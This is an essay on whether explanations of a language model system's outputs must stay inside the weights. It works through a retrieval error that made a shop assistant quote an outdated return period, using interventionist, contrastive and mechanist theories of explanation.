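# Whether explanations of language model behaviour must stay inside the weights

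## What produces an output when a language model is in use?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, which then stay the same between conversations until someone retrains it. Most people use such a network through chatbots, search assistants and coding agents, in which ordinary software around the network supplies it with text, picks tokens from its probabilities and acts on the result.

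When one of these products gives a wrong answer, researchers who study the insides of neural networks look for the reason in the weights and in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Engineers who maintain the product are more likely to look at the documents, the instructions and the surrounding code. It is an open question whether the engineers' findings explain the output or only describe the model's input.

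### Model and system

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define a language model as a neural network that takes input tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. They define a language model system as a software object with a language model somewhere in its flow of control. A model combined with a rule for picking one token from the distribution is already a system, and products with search, memory, tools and several models are more complex systems. They write, "Though models may think, only systems behave." On these definitions, a model outputs a long list of probabilities, while a sentence, a refund or a deleted file is the output of a system.

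Engineers call the code around the model a harness. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The harness calls the model, runs the tools it requests and ends the run. When several models are available, the harness also picks which one acts at each step (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026). In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) exclude the weights, the training data and the environment the system works on, such as the code it is editing, from the harness. They concede that this boundary "is not always sharp", because developers train models in later rounds with particular harnesses in place. This training presumably builds some of a harness's conventions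 into the weights.

The distinction between model and harness matters when deciding which of them to credit for an ability. Gertler and colleagues cite a programming test of 50 tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The sixfold ratio is shaky because it compares one solved task with six and, as they note, the comparison did not equalise computing effort. They also cite a comparison in which GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks on CORE-Bench in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in a general one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* accordingly treats any test of an agent (a system that acts through tools in a loop) as a test of harness and model together.

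### One answer, from request to reply

Suppose a shop has an assistant on its website. The shop used to accept returns for 30 days and now accepts them for 14. Its staff wrote a new page about returns, but the old page is still among the documents that the assistant searches. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots, and the assistant replies, "You have 30 days to return this."

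The customer typed one line, but the model receives much more, because the harness first builds a context, meaning all the tokens the model takes in before it produces the next one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's request comes after a system message, definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, a note on file and network permissions, any instructions the user has saved, and a description of the working folder. The provider's server supplies the system message, so even the firm that runs a harness does not write the whole context. The shop's context would contain the shop's instructions, a description of a tool for looking up orders, the conversation so far and the question about the boots. The customer's wording and the earlier conversation vary between runs, while the instructions and the code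 normally stay the same.

The next step is retrieval, in which the harness searches the document store and copies the best-matching passages into the context. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in such systems, distinguishes the whole store from the part that a search returns at a given moment. Only the returned part reaches the model. In the shop, both pages are in the store, and the search returns a passage from the old one. A search based on meaning can easily make this mistake, because the old page is as much about returns as the new one. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated material tends to fail without any visible sign, since it can be false and still highly relevant to the query.

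Two runs may well use identical search code and still retrieve different passages. Staff may have edited the document store between runs, or somebody may have rebuilt the index, and a customer who phrases her question differently may get the right page. The timing of retrieval also affects what is in the context. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that retrieve once, at the start of a task, from those that retrieve again during it. In a system that retrieves once, an outdated passage could stay in the context after the shop had corrected the page it came from.

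Now the model runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why such systems behave differently from run to run, give the arithmetic. The network turns the tokens of the context into vectors and passes them through its layers. An operation called attention lets the vector at the last position draw on earlier positions, among them the "30 days" in the retrieved passage. Call the final vector at that last position *h*. The network multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and adds a further set of learned numbers *b*:

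$$z = Wh + b$$

This gives every candidate token *i* a score $z_i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* is a setting that the operator chooses. The vector *h* and all the intermediate vectors before it are activations. *W* and *b* are weights, which are the same in every run. The model computes new activations for each context, but the same weights, context and numerical conditions always produce the same activations.

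However, providers can change the weights without notice by putting a new version of a model behind an unchanged name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns. Users also rarely control the numerical conditions. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and that order can depend on which other people's requests the server processes in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how such a small difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several processors and models and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the old page makes "30" almost certain, other traffic on the server is therefore unlikely to explain that token.

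Next, a part of the system called the decoder picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy support agent with four possible next tokens, for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request. At a temperature of 1, the tokens' scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A decoder that always takes the most likely token picks the order lookup, while one that draws at random according to the probabilities picks escalation about one time in five, with the same weights, context and activations. The probability of the order lookup rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2. The decoder's settings stay the same from run to run, but the random draw varies unless the operator fixes it too.

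The system appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Once the context includes "You have 30", those tokens help determine what follows, just as the retrieved passage does.

Some of the model's output is meant for the harness rather than the customer. For example, the model may generate a request, in an agreed format, to look up the date of her order. The harness recognises the format, runs the lookup, appends the result as text and calls the model again. Bolin explains that Codex repeats this until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request. Even with the random draws fixed, the same tool code may return different results in two runs, because orders, clocks and web pages change.

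The whole process fits in two lines. Write θ for the weights, $c_t$ for the context at step *t*, $y_t$ for the token that the decoder picks, and $r_t$ for the text of a tool result, which is empty at most steps:

$$y_t \sim p(y \mid \theta, c_t)$$

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus y_t \oplus r_t$$

The symbol ∼ means "drawn at random from", and ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. The probabilities *p* already include the effect of the temperature. Retrieved passages are part of the starting context, or enter as a tool result if the model requests the search. Activations are left out because θ and $c_t$ together determine them, apart from rounding. θ has no subscript *t* because nothing in the conversation changes it. Anything the system retains from one step to the next is in the context or in a store outside the model.

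The second line has an exception. A context can exceed the maximum length a model accepts, and when a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter stand-in. The new context is then no longer the old one plus an addition. A stand-in for the shop's conversation might keep "30 days" and lose the passage it came from.

### Which of these explains the answer?

Why did the assistant reply "30 days" when the policy is 14? There are at least six candidates.

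- The weights: training produced a network that tends to repeat figures from passages in its context. Or perhaps 30 days was so common in the training text that the network would have favoured it anyway.
- The activations: while the network processed this context, particular internal steps carried "30" from the passage to the place where the answer needed a number.
- The page: it had the old period on it, and nobody had taken it out of the store.
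- The retrieval index: it ranked the old page above the new one, or nobody had rebuilt it since the policy changed.
- The instructions: the shop had asked for answers based on the retrieved passages and had not asked for any check on their dates.
- The harness: it passed the passage along without a date, and no later step compared the reply with the present policy.

All six explanations can be true together, but the people who offer them still disagree, often without noticing that they disagree about different things. The IEEE Computer Society has published a description of an assistant in a similar position, where retrieval returns outdated data and the model answers anyway. According to that description, what looks like a hallucination, a falsehood the model made up, is often a failure of the system. An interpretability researcher could accept every fact in the description and still reply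 that nobody has yet explained why the network used the retrieved passage as it did.

There are three claims to distinguish. The first, the weights-only claim, is that only an internal explanation, one that cites weights and activations, explains an output. On this view, the page is just the input on which the explanation has to work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the reason for a model's prediction in its internal mechanisms, which can sound like the weights-only claim, but they do not extend the point to systems.

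Their view of systems is closer to the shared-explanation claim. They hold that the weights and activations explain what the model does with a given context, but that other things help to explain what the system does. They define mechanistic interpretability, the project of explaining networks by their inner workings, as a study of models, and call that focus a historical accident. They also expect mechanistic explanations to fall short where the relation between model and system is complicated. On this view, the old returns page helps to explain the reply because it acts on the mechanism from outside.

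The extended-mechanism claim goes further, treating the page, the index or the order lookup as part of the mechanism itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to this claim, arguing that agency is "not located in the model alone" and arises from the model's coupling with its surroundings. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott asks how far such a claim should reach. He finds it odd to count the whole internet as part of a system that has a search engine, but less odd to count the model, its calls to other software and the web pages it opens in a given operation. By that standard, the system that answered the customer includes the old returns page but not the new one, which no search returned.

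An argument for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for an argument for another. Suppose an engineer deletes the old page, asks again and gets "14 days". This counts against the weights-only claim, but it does not make the page a component, just as lengthening a car's braking distance does not make rain part of the car. Or suppose a researcher shows that the page affected the reply only through the activations. Defenders of all three claims can accept this, because the page could hardly have affected the reply any other way. The formula does not settle the question either, because its notation does not mark one of θ and $c_t$ as machinery and the other as material.

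An explanation of the 30-day answer might have to stay with the weights and activations, it might also be allowed to cite the page, or the page might itself be part of the mechanism. Which of these is right depends on what makes a cause explanatory and on where a mechanism ends. Someone could know every step of how the shop's assistant runs and still be unsure about both.

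## When does citing a cause explain an output?

When the shop's assistant told its customer that she had 30 days to return her purchase, the old returns page was in the context, the weights had particular values, and the shop's website had a blue header. The header does not explain the reply, and a theory of explanation should account for that. According to interventionism, a theory associated mainly with the philosopher James Woodward, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, with the rest held fixed, would change the outcome. Making the header green would not have changed the reply. If the returns page had listed 14 days instead, the reply probably would have changed, so the page probably helps explain it.

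### Changing one thing at a time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a theory on which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or change how probable its values are. The intervention must affect E only through C. An engineer who deletes the old page and rebuilds the search index at the same time has not met this condition, because she cannot tell which change altered the reply. Replacing the old page with the new one is better, although the pages may also differ in length and wording. The cleanest intervention is to change only the "30" in the old passage to "14".

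A causal explanation needs a generalisation that links cause to effect, and the value that the cause actually had. Together they must let us answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. In the encyclopedia's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills are irrelevant, since he would not have become pregnant without them either.

In a language model, the weights supply the generalisation, because they fix which probabilities follow from any context, and the context supplies the value. The weights alone therefore don't determine the answer "30 days", just as the formula for compound interest alone doesn't determine somebody's bank balance. A defender of the weights-only claim can also cite the activations, which at some layer already carry "30" and which the remaining weights turn into the answer. That explanation is complete in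 form, and a researcher can test it by altering those activations. Internal explanations therefore count under interventionism, but so do explanations that cite the page, because editing the page also changes the answer.

The defender might reply that the page is only an indirect cause of the answer. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) apply Woodward's account to neural networks and define a direct cause as one that changes the effect while every other variable stays fixed. If a researcher edits the page but holds all the activations at their old values, the model still answers "30 days", so the page is an indirect cause. But activations in the early layers are also indirect causes, because they affect the answer through later activations. If only direct causes could explain the answer, little would explain it besides the last vector and the last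 matrix. Millière and Buckner also deny that a complete mathematical description of a network would, on its own, explain what the network does in a particular context. They call the belief that such descriptions settle questions about causes the "Re-description Fallacy".

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, observes that high-level factors pass the interventionist test just as well as fine-grained physical ones. "The page had the wrong figure" passes, and so would a list of ten thousand activation values. She objects that Woodward's account then seems to rank the list higher, because finer detail answers more what-if questions. That would favour the weights-only claim. Michael Strevens's rival theory favours less detail, because it leaves out everything that was not needed for the outcome. Most of those activation values could presumably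 have been slightly different without changing the output "30", so his theory would exclude them. Strevens does allow that an explanation which takes the workings of some part for granted could be deepened by explaining those workings. There may therefore be more to learn inside the network, but the page would still be a cause.

One reason to look inside a model is to find out how far a generalisation holds. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) requires an explanatory relationship to remain stable under some changes, but not to be a law of nature. Hooke's law fails when a spring is stretched too far, but it still explains the spring's behaviour up to that point. Similarly, the engineer's rule that the assistant answers "30" whenever the search returns the old page might hold for every wording customers use, but fail once the shop tells the model to check dates.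 Someone who knew how the network handles dates might be able to predict where the rule fails.

The test can also miss real causes. *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* (Yablo, 2000) describes causes that have "understudies", events that would have produced the effect if the real cause had been absent. If training alone would have led the model to "30 days", deleting the page would not change the answer, even if the model did take the figure from the page on this occasion. Changing the figure on the page to 17, which training text is unlikely to favour, would reveal the model's dependence on the page.

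In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) draw on interpretability findings to argue that many mechanisms in a network contribute to an output in parallel, and that several combinations of them can each suffice for a task while none is indispensable. If so, a researcher who switches off one part and sees no change cannot conclude that the part was inactive.

### Why 30 rather than 14?

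The philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton both argued that a why-question usually asks why one thing happened rather than another, even if the alternative is unstated. The alternative affects what counts as an answer. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), citing Lipton, describes causes as central to explanation because they make the difference between an outcome occurring and not occurring.

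In the shop example, the assistant answered "30 days" rather than "14 days" because the passage in its context had the old figure. But that passage can't explain why this model relied on the page when another model, given the same page and instructions, did not. That explanation has to lie in a difference between the models. If instead the same model told one customer "30" and the next "14", the weights can't explain the difference, because they were the same both times. The likely explanation is that the customers worded their questions differently and the search returned different passages. The shop's instructions are the first place to look for why the assistant gave a figure at all rather than passing the customer to a member of staff.

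A factor present on both sides of a contrast cannot explain the difference between them, but the difference may still depend on that factor. For example, if two models treat the same outdated page differently, the page cannot explain why, but they could not differ in this way without it.

I don't think a contrast always leaves only one right answer, though. "Why 30 rather than 14?" has no definite answer until we specify which case we are comparing with this one. The same model might have answered "14" with the new page, and a more suspicious model might have answered "14" with the old page. An engineer who blames the page and a researcher who blames the weights can both be right if they have different comparisons in mind.

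### Triggering and structuring causes

The customer's question explains why the assistant replied when it did, but not why a question like hers leads to a reply like that. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, makes this distinction between triggering and structuring causes. An effect regularly follows its triggering cause, and a structuring cause is whatever makes the trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

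Applying this directly to a language model would make the context the trigger and the weights the structure. There is some support for the second half of this mapping. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes how training typically starts from random weights and updates them so that the network predicts tokens better. Training therefore plays roughly the same role for the model as programming does for the cursor.

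The first half works less well. The shop's instruction to answer from retrieved passages is part of the context, but it is a structuring cause, because it stays the same from one customer to the next and makes retrieved figures turn up in replies. The old page can be either kind of cause. Relative to the customer's question, it is a structuring cause, since it was in the document store for months and made questions about returns lead to "30 days". Relative to the model's run, its arrival in the context is a trigger, and the weights account for what follows. A change of weights can also be a trigger. If a provider replaces a model overnight and the replies are different in the morning, the replacement explains why they changed then. Whether something is a trigger or a structuring cause in Dretske's sense depends on which event one picks as the trigger, not on whether it is inside the network.

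*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports critics' objection that Dretske's earlier work on mental states explained why a type of state causes one type of movement rather than another, when they wanted an explanation of each single case. The same objection applies to some explanations of language models. A model's tendency to copy figures from passages explains a pattern across thousands of replies, but explaining a particular reply also requires the passage the model was given and the decoder's random draw.

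### How much of the answer is due to the weights?

Suppose testers run two models, A and B, with both the old page and the new one, keeping the instructions, the customer's wording and the decoder's settings fixed. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Probability of "30 days" (invented) | Old page | New page | Effect of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
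| Effect of the model | 0.55 | 0.00 | |

Swapping the pages changes the probability by 0.90 in model A and by 0.35 in model B. Swapping the models changes it by 0.55 with the old page and not at all with the new one. Each figure measures the effect of one swap, but together they don't give the page and the model fixed shares of the answer, because the shares depend on which changes first. Moving from model B with the new page to model A with the old page raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95. If the page changes first, it adds 0.35 and the model adds the other 0.55, which is 61% of the rise. If the model changes first, it adds nothing and the page adds the full 0.90.

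Averaging over the two orders would credit the model with 0.275, or 31%, and some methods that score individual sources do this. This is a convention for dividing credit. Swapping the models never changes the probability by 0.275, whichever page is in the context.

The effect of the model would depend on the page even if we replaced probabilities with another scale that keeps the order of the values, because the two models would still tie with the new page and differ with the old one.

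Some causes do add up neatly. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height *Y* depends on the amounts of water $X_1$ and fertiliser $X_2$ it receives, with *U* for unknown errors:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

Here an extra litre of water adds the same height however much fertiliser the plant gets, so the order of the changes would not matter, and one could say how much of the height difference between two plants came from the water. The table does not follow such a formula.

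The table also leaves open how to explain a single unlikely reply. Model B answers "30 days" in only 40% of runs with the old page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describes one model of probabilistic causes on which the page can still explain that answer, because a cause may explain an outcome that remained unlikely, as long as no backup cause was at work. In the other 60% of runs, the page made the actual reply less likely, so something else has to explain it.

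*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) argues against assigning genes and environments shares of the responsibility for an outcome. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks to decide who contributed more. Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The table above is a small norm of reaction, with models in place of genotypes and pages in place of environments.

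Statisticians get around the problem with the analysis of variance. They use it to estimate how much of the variation across a population is associated with each factor, rather than to explain a single outcome. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which combinations of factors are common in that population.

A cause's share of the variance depends on how common each condition is, as the invented example illustrates. Suppose a firm runs assistants for many shops, half on model A and half on model B, and half the searches on each model return an old page. The choice of model then accounts for 14% of the variance in the probability of "30 days", the page for 72%, and their interaction for the remaining 14%. If the shops neglect their pages until 95% of searches return an old one, the model's share rises to 76% and the interaction's falls to 4%, although neither network has changed and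 both respond to each page as before. Updating the pages would still lower the probability to 0.05 on both models. Lewontin made the same point about heritability, noting that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 in some population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment.

He also noted that removing a source of variation can increase total variation. If the firm in the first scenario moves every shop to model A, the variance goes up by about half, because A reacts more strongly to the page.

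Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring effects and measurable factors, which obscures how hard it is to identify the factors that produce an observed difference. The same criticism applies to the table. "Model A" refers to billions of numbers, and an internal explanation is needed to find out which of them matter, because the 0.55 doesn't show this.

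### Is this a matter of taste?

If the right explanation depends on the question, the model's provider can ask why the context contained an old page, the shop can ask why the model trusted that page, and each will blame the other. A sceptic could conclude that explanations merely reflect what people want to hear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept part of this view. They doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and hold that the most important level of description depends largely on researchers' aims.

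People choose which question to ask, but their interests don't change the answer. Someone interested in model A's faults may ask why it says "30 days" more often than model B when both have the new page, but in the table it doesn't. Someone else may want to know what percentage of a bad reply is due to the weights, perhaps to divide a bill, but no such percentage exists for these two models.

The question also determines what evidence an answer needs. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) separates claims about a single fitted model, the observed sample, the wider population and the causal mechanism, and requires stronger support for each than for the one before. A pattern that holds across a population may not match the causal mechanism, and a claim about the mechanism needs an intervention or another way of identifying causes. Yao's *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable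 AI* (2021) similarly argues that "explanation" covers several types with different standards, including those that expose a model's inner mechanisms and those that make its output understandable.

The sceptic is right that a provider that varies only the page will find only effects of the page. This is a good reason to fill in the whole table before blaming anybody, but it doesn't mean that the person filling it in gets to choose the entries.

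Language model researchers have a wider range of questions than the shop does. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, classifies the field's explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It uses these axes to map work on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its context, and grokking, where a network suddenly starts to handle new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

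The returns reply can illustrate the axes. Explanations of it can differ in temporal scope, since an account of the activations covers the moment of the reply, while an account of how the model came to copy figures covers months of training. They can also differ in scope of generalisation, since one might hold only for this reply and another for most models that read retrieved passages. For levels, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) borrows a scheme from cognitive science that separates the function that shaped a system, the solution it found and the realisation of that solution in weights and units. Explanations also differ in their methods of analysis. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defends experiments in which researchers vary the prompt and observe what the model does, as a complement to mechanistic interpretability. Changing "30" to "14" in the old page is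 close to such an experiment.

The taxonomy in the ICML paper is meant to be both descriptive and normative, a guide to what a more mature science of language models would require. Judging by their names, none of its four axes distinguishes causes inside a model from causes outside it. Two explanations of the "30 days" reply could have the same temporal scope and generality even if one cites the page and the other cites the activations.

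## What counts as a mechanism, and where does it end?

Under interventionism, the old returns page and the activations both count as causes of the "30 days" reply. The theory does not distinguish the working parts of whatever produced the reply from outside things that acted on those parts. Philosophers of biology developed that distinction in their account of mechanisms, because a living cell depends on many things that are not part of its machinery.

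### Parts, activities and organisation

The most cited definition comes from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities are what these do: the first cell releases the molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the second. Machamer and colleagues insist on activities because an object causes nothing just by existing; penicillin, for example, clears up pneumonia through what it does.

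A complete description of a mechanism covers every step from start to finish, and if nobody can specify what happens at a step, the explanation has a gap. "The page had the old figure, so the assistant answered 30" has such a gap because it leaves out everything between the page and the answer.

In *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart pumps blood only if its chambers contract and its valves prevent backflow in the right places and at the right times. Each operation typically has an active part and a passive one. When the chambers contract, the blood they push is passive, but it is still part of the circulatory system. Text in a model's context is likewise passive while the model reads it, but that alone does not rule it out as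 part of a mechanism.

Neither definition fixes where a mechanism ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly described how scientists use the word instead of giving necessary and sufficient conditions. But they still need a boundary. Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* requires a good explanation of this type to describe "all and only" the relevant components, along with their activities and organisation (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, 2025).

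A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a small roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. They argue that there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole, only a mechanism for its backing away, another for its digestion, and so on. The phrase "the mechanism of a language model" is incomplete for the same reason. A mechanism's boundaries also need not match those of an object. The mechanism by which nerve cells signal to each other spans two cells, and riverbank erosion has a mechanism even though no single object does the eroding.

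### Components and earlier causes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of explaining an event. An etiological explanation describes what led up to the event, such as the evolution and development behind a worm's response to touch. A constitutive explanation describes the components within the event and how they work together, such as the neurons that respond to the touch and the muscles they drive.

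An etiological explanation of the reply from the shop's assistant might be that staff forgot to delete a page in the spring. A constitutive explanation would follow the process from the customer's question to the words on her screen. Both are causal, since the components in the constitutive explanation act on one another and each step causes the next. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats both as ways of placing a thing in the causal structure of the world, the first by looking back to its causes and the second by looking inward to its organised parts. So the page can explain the reply without being a component of the mechanism, and a researcher who finds components has also found causes.

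Components do differ from causes in one respect, since they cannot cause the whole process they belong to. Craver and colleagues cite David Lewis's example that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half. If the model copies "30" from the passage while the assistant answers the customer, the copying is part of the answering. It causes the later steps and the final words, but not the answering as a whole, because it would then have to cause itself.

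### Craver's two-way test

In his 2007 book, Craver proposed an experimental test, which he called mutual manipulability, for whether an item is a component of a mechanism. The item must be part of the system. Some change to what the item does must change the phenomenon, and some change to the phenomenon, such as starting it, must change what the item does.

Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, illustrates the test with work on monkeys' sense of touch. In the 1960s Vernon Mountcastle's group applied a vibrating stimulus to monkeys' skin and recorded from single neurons in the part of the brain that handles touch. Some neurons fired in time with the vibration. This was the downward half of the test, in which experimenters start the phenomenon and observe the part. It left open whether the monkeys used those signals or the firing was a side effect. In 1998 Romo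 and colleagues carried out the other half. They trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses applied directly to the same type of neuron. The monkeys performed as well as before.

Kaplan wanted to use this test to settle whether thinking can extend beyond the brain. Each side in that dispute had been relying on a definition of thinking that the other rejected. He first dismissed some simpler ways of drawing the line, including physical boundaries such as skin, which are unreliable. A gecko, for example, climbs because tiny hairs on its feet bond with the wall at very short range, and its grip depends on the wall's surface as well as on the hairs.

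Another proposal, from Herbert Simon and John Haugeland, is to draw boundaries where interactions become sparse. This would support stopping at the edge of the model, since billions of numbers interact inside it while only tokens go in and only probabilities come out. Kaplan objects that a strong interaction with a mechanism doesn't make something part of it. A toaster depends heavily on electric current, but the generator that supplies the current is not part of the toasting mechanism. Nor do sparse interactions prove that something is outside the mechanism, since they may only mark the boundary between two of its components. A resistor has simple connections to the rest of a circuit, and another of the same value could replace it, yet it is a component of the circuit.

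The two-way test handles such cases better. Doubling or halving gravity changes how people reach for targets, but reaching does not change gravity. The reverse is true of blood flow in the brain. It rises shortly after neurons become active, which is why scanners can use it to track thinking, but Kaplan argues that suppressing only that delayed rise would not affect the thinking. In the shop, a log of every reply is like the blood flow, because it grows whenever the assistant answers, but deleting it does not change the answers.

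Kaplan's positive example is an experiment by Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorising it. When the experimenters made them keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, the task took roughly three times as long. Because doing the task changes people's eye movements and restricting those movements slows the task, Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are components of the mechanism for copying and not just something that accompanies it.

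He says the test is only a sufficient condition, so an item can fail it and still be a component. That is in some tension with his treating gravity's failure as principled grounds for leaving gravity out. On Craver and colleagues' more cautious reading of the 2007 test, an item is irrelevant if influence runs in neither direction, but if it runs in only one, the test doesn't settle whether the item is relevant.

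### Does the test let in too much?

Krickel (2020), in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, objects that Kaplan's argument would count too many things as parts of thinking. A person finding their way out of a maze moves their legs, and tying their legs together would change how they perform. Legs therefore pass the test for maze-solving, and arms pass it for copying blocks. She accepts that limbs are often components of the mechanisms for such behaviour, but not that this makes them components of thinking. She therefore adds the condition that cognitive components must be "behavior unspecific", meaning roughly that their role is not tied to one particular behaviour.

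Her objection limits what anyone can conclude about language model systems. The code that displays the assistant's words on the customer's screen is part of the mechanism for replying to the customer, much as legs are part of the mechanism for leaving a maze, but that is no reason to think the code contains any knowledge about returns. Likewise, showing that a database is part of the mechanism for replying would not by itself show that it takes part in any reasoning.

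Baumgartner and Gebharter made a more basic objection in 2016, which Craver and colleagues set out in detail. Under the interventionist rule, a change must reach the effect only through its cause. But a phenomenon such as answering a customer consists of its steps, so any change to the whole is already a change to some of them. The downward half of the test appears to require changing the answering while leaving all the steps alone, then checking whether one of them changes in response, which nobody could do even in principle. Treating the whole as a cause of its parts doesn't help, since the two overlap and nothing can cause itself.

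### The 2021 revision

Craver and colleagues reply that experimenters never intervened on a whole in the first place. Somebody who studies how the worm backs away taps its head. The tap comes before the process and the backward movement comes after it, so the experimenter has acted on the input, which is distinct from all the components. On this basis they replace the old test with three experiments and a condition that links them:

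1. Supply the input while blocking the part, and the output changes or fails to occur. (Tap the worm with its touch neuron disabled, and it does not back away.)
2. Stimulate the part directly, and the output occurs. (Send current into the neuron, and the worm backs away.)
3. Supply the input, and both the part's activity and the output occur. (Tap the worm, and the neuron fires as the worm backs away.)
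4. The activity in these experiments must be of the same kind and in overlapping ranges.

The fourth condition excludes a false chain from brushing the worm's head to killing the neuron. Brushing the head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill it, but brushing produces a firing rate far below the lethal one.

The revision removes the impossible experiment, because every intervention now runs from an earlier event to a later one. Researchers also no longer have to establish in advance that the item is part of the system, as Craver's original wording required. The revision defines a component as something that lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen had already proposed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014). Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new version does not provide the clarity that Craver and colleagues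 claim for it. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind.

Some real components still fail the test. Removing one kidney may not change a person's blood, because the other kidney takes over. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal axle turns, is part of the machinery that converts pedalling into movement, but pedalling does not alter it and stimulating it cannot drive the bicycle. Every mechanism relies on stable structures like this, but the experiments detect only what changes as the mechanism runs.

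### Six candidates

To run the revised test on a language model, we first have to name an input and an output. There are three natural ways to do this. We can describe the model as turning a context into next-token probabilities, the system as turning a customer's question into a reply, or the system and a customer as settling a return over several exchanges. The table applies the test to six items under each description.

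| | Context to probabilities | Question to reply | Several exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head that copies "30" | Component | Component | Component |
| Retrieved passage | Outside: part of the input | Component | Component |
| Read-only database | Outside: earlier cause | Searching is a component; stored text undecided | Same as for one reply |
| Memory file | Outside: earlier cause | Same as the database if only read | Component |
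| Customer | Outside: earlier cause | Outside: source of the input | Component |
| Power supply | Background condition | Background condition | Background condition |

An attention head is one of many small units in a model that each move selected information from earlier positions to later ones. Suppose a researcher suspects that one head carries "30" from the returns passage to the place where the answer needs a number. She runs the model on the context with the old passage and records the head's output. She then changes the figure to "14", records the head's output again, and substitutes the second output into the first run. If "30" becomes less probable, blocking the head's usual contribution has changed the result. She also does the reverse, inserting the "30" output into the run with "14" in the passage. If "30" becomes more probable there, the head has passed all three experiments.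 Both outputs come from ordinary runs, so the matching condition holds too.

If she had multiplied the head's output by fifty instead, she would have learned little about normal operation from a rise in "30". If the first substitution has no effect, another head may be performing the same function.

Experiments on language models differ in one way from the second experiment that Craver and colleagues describe. The worm backs away when experimenters put a current into its neuron, even though nobody taps it, but a model computes nothing without some context. Experiments on models therefore have to keep a question in the context and vary only the part, which is a reasonable adaptation.

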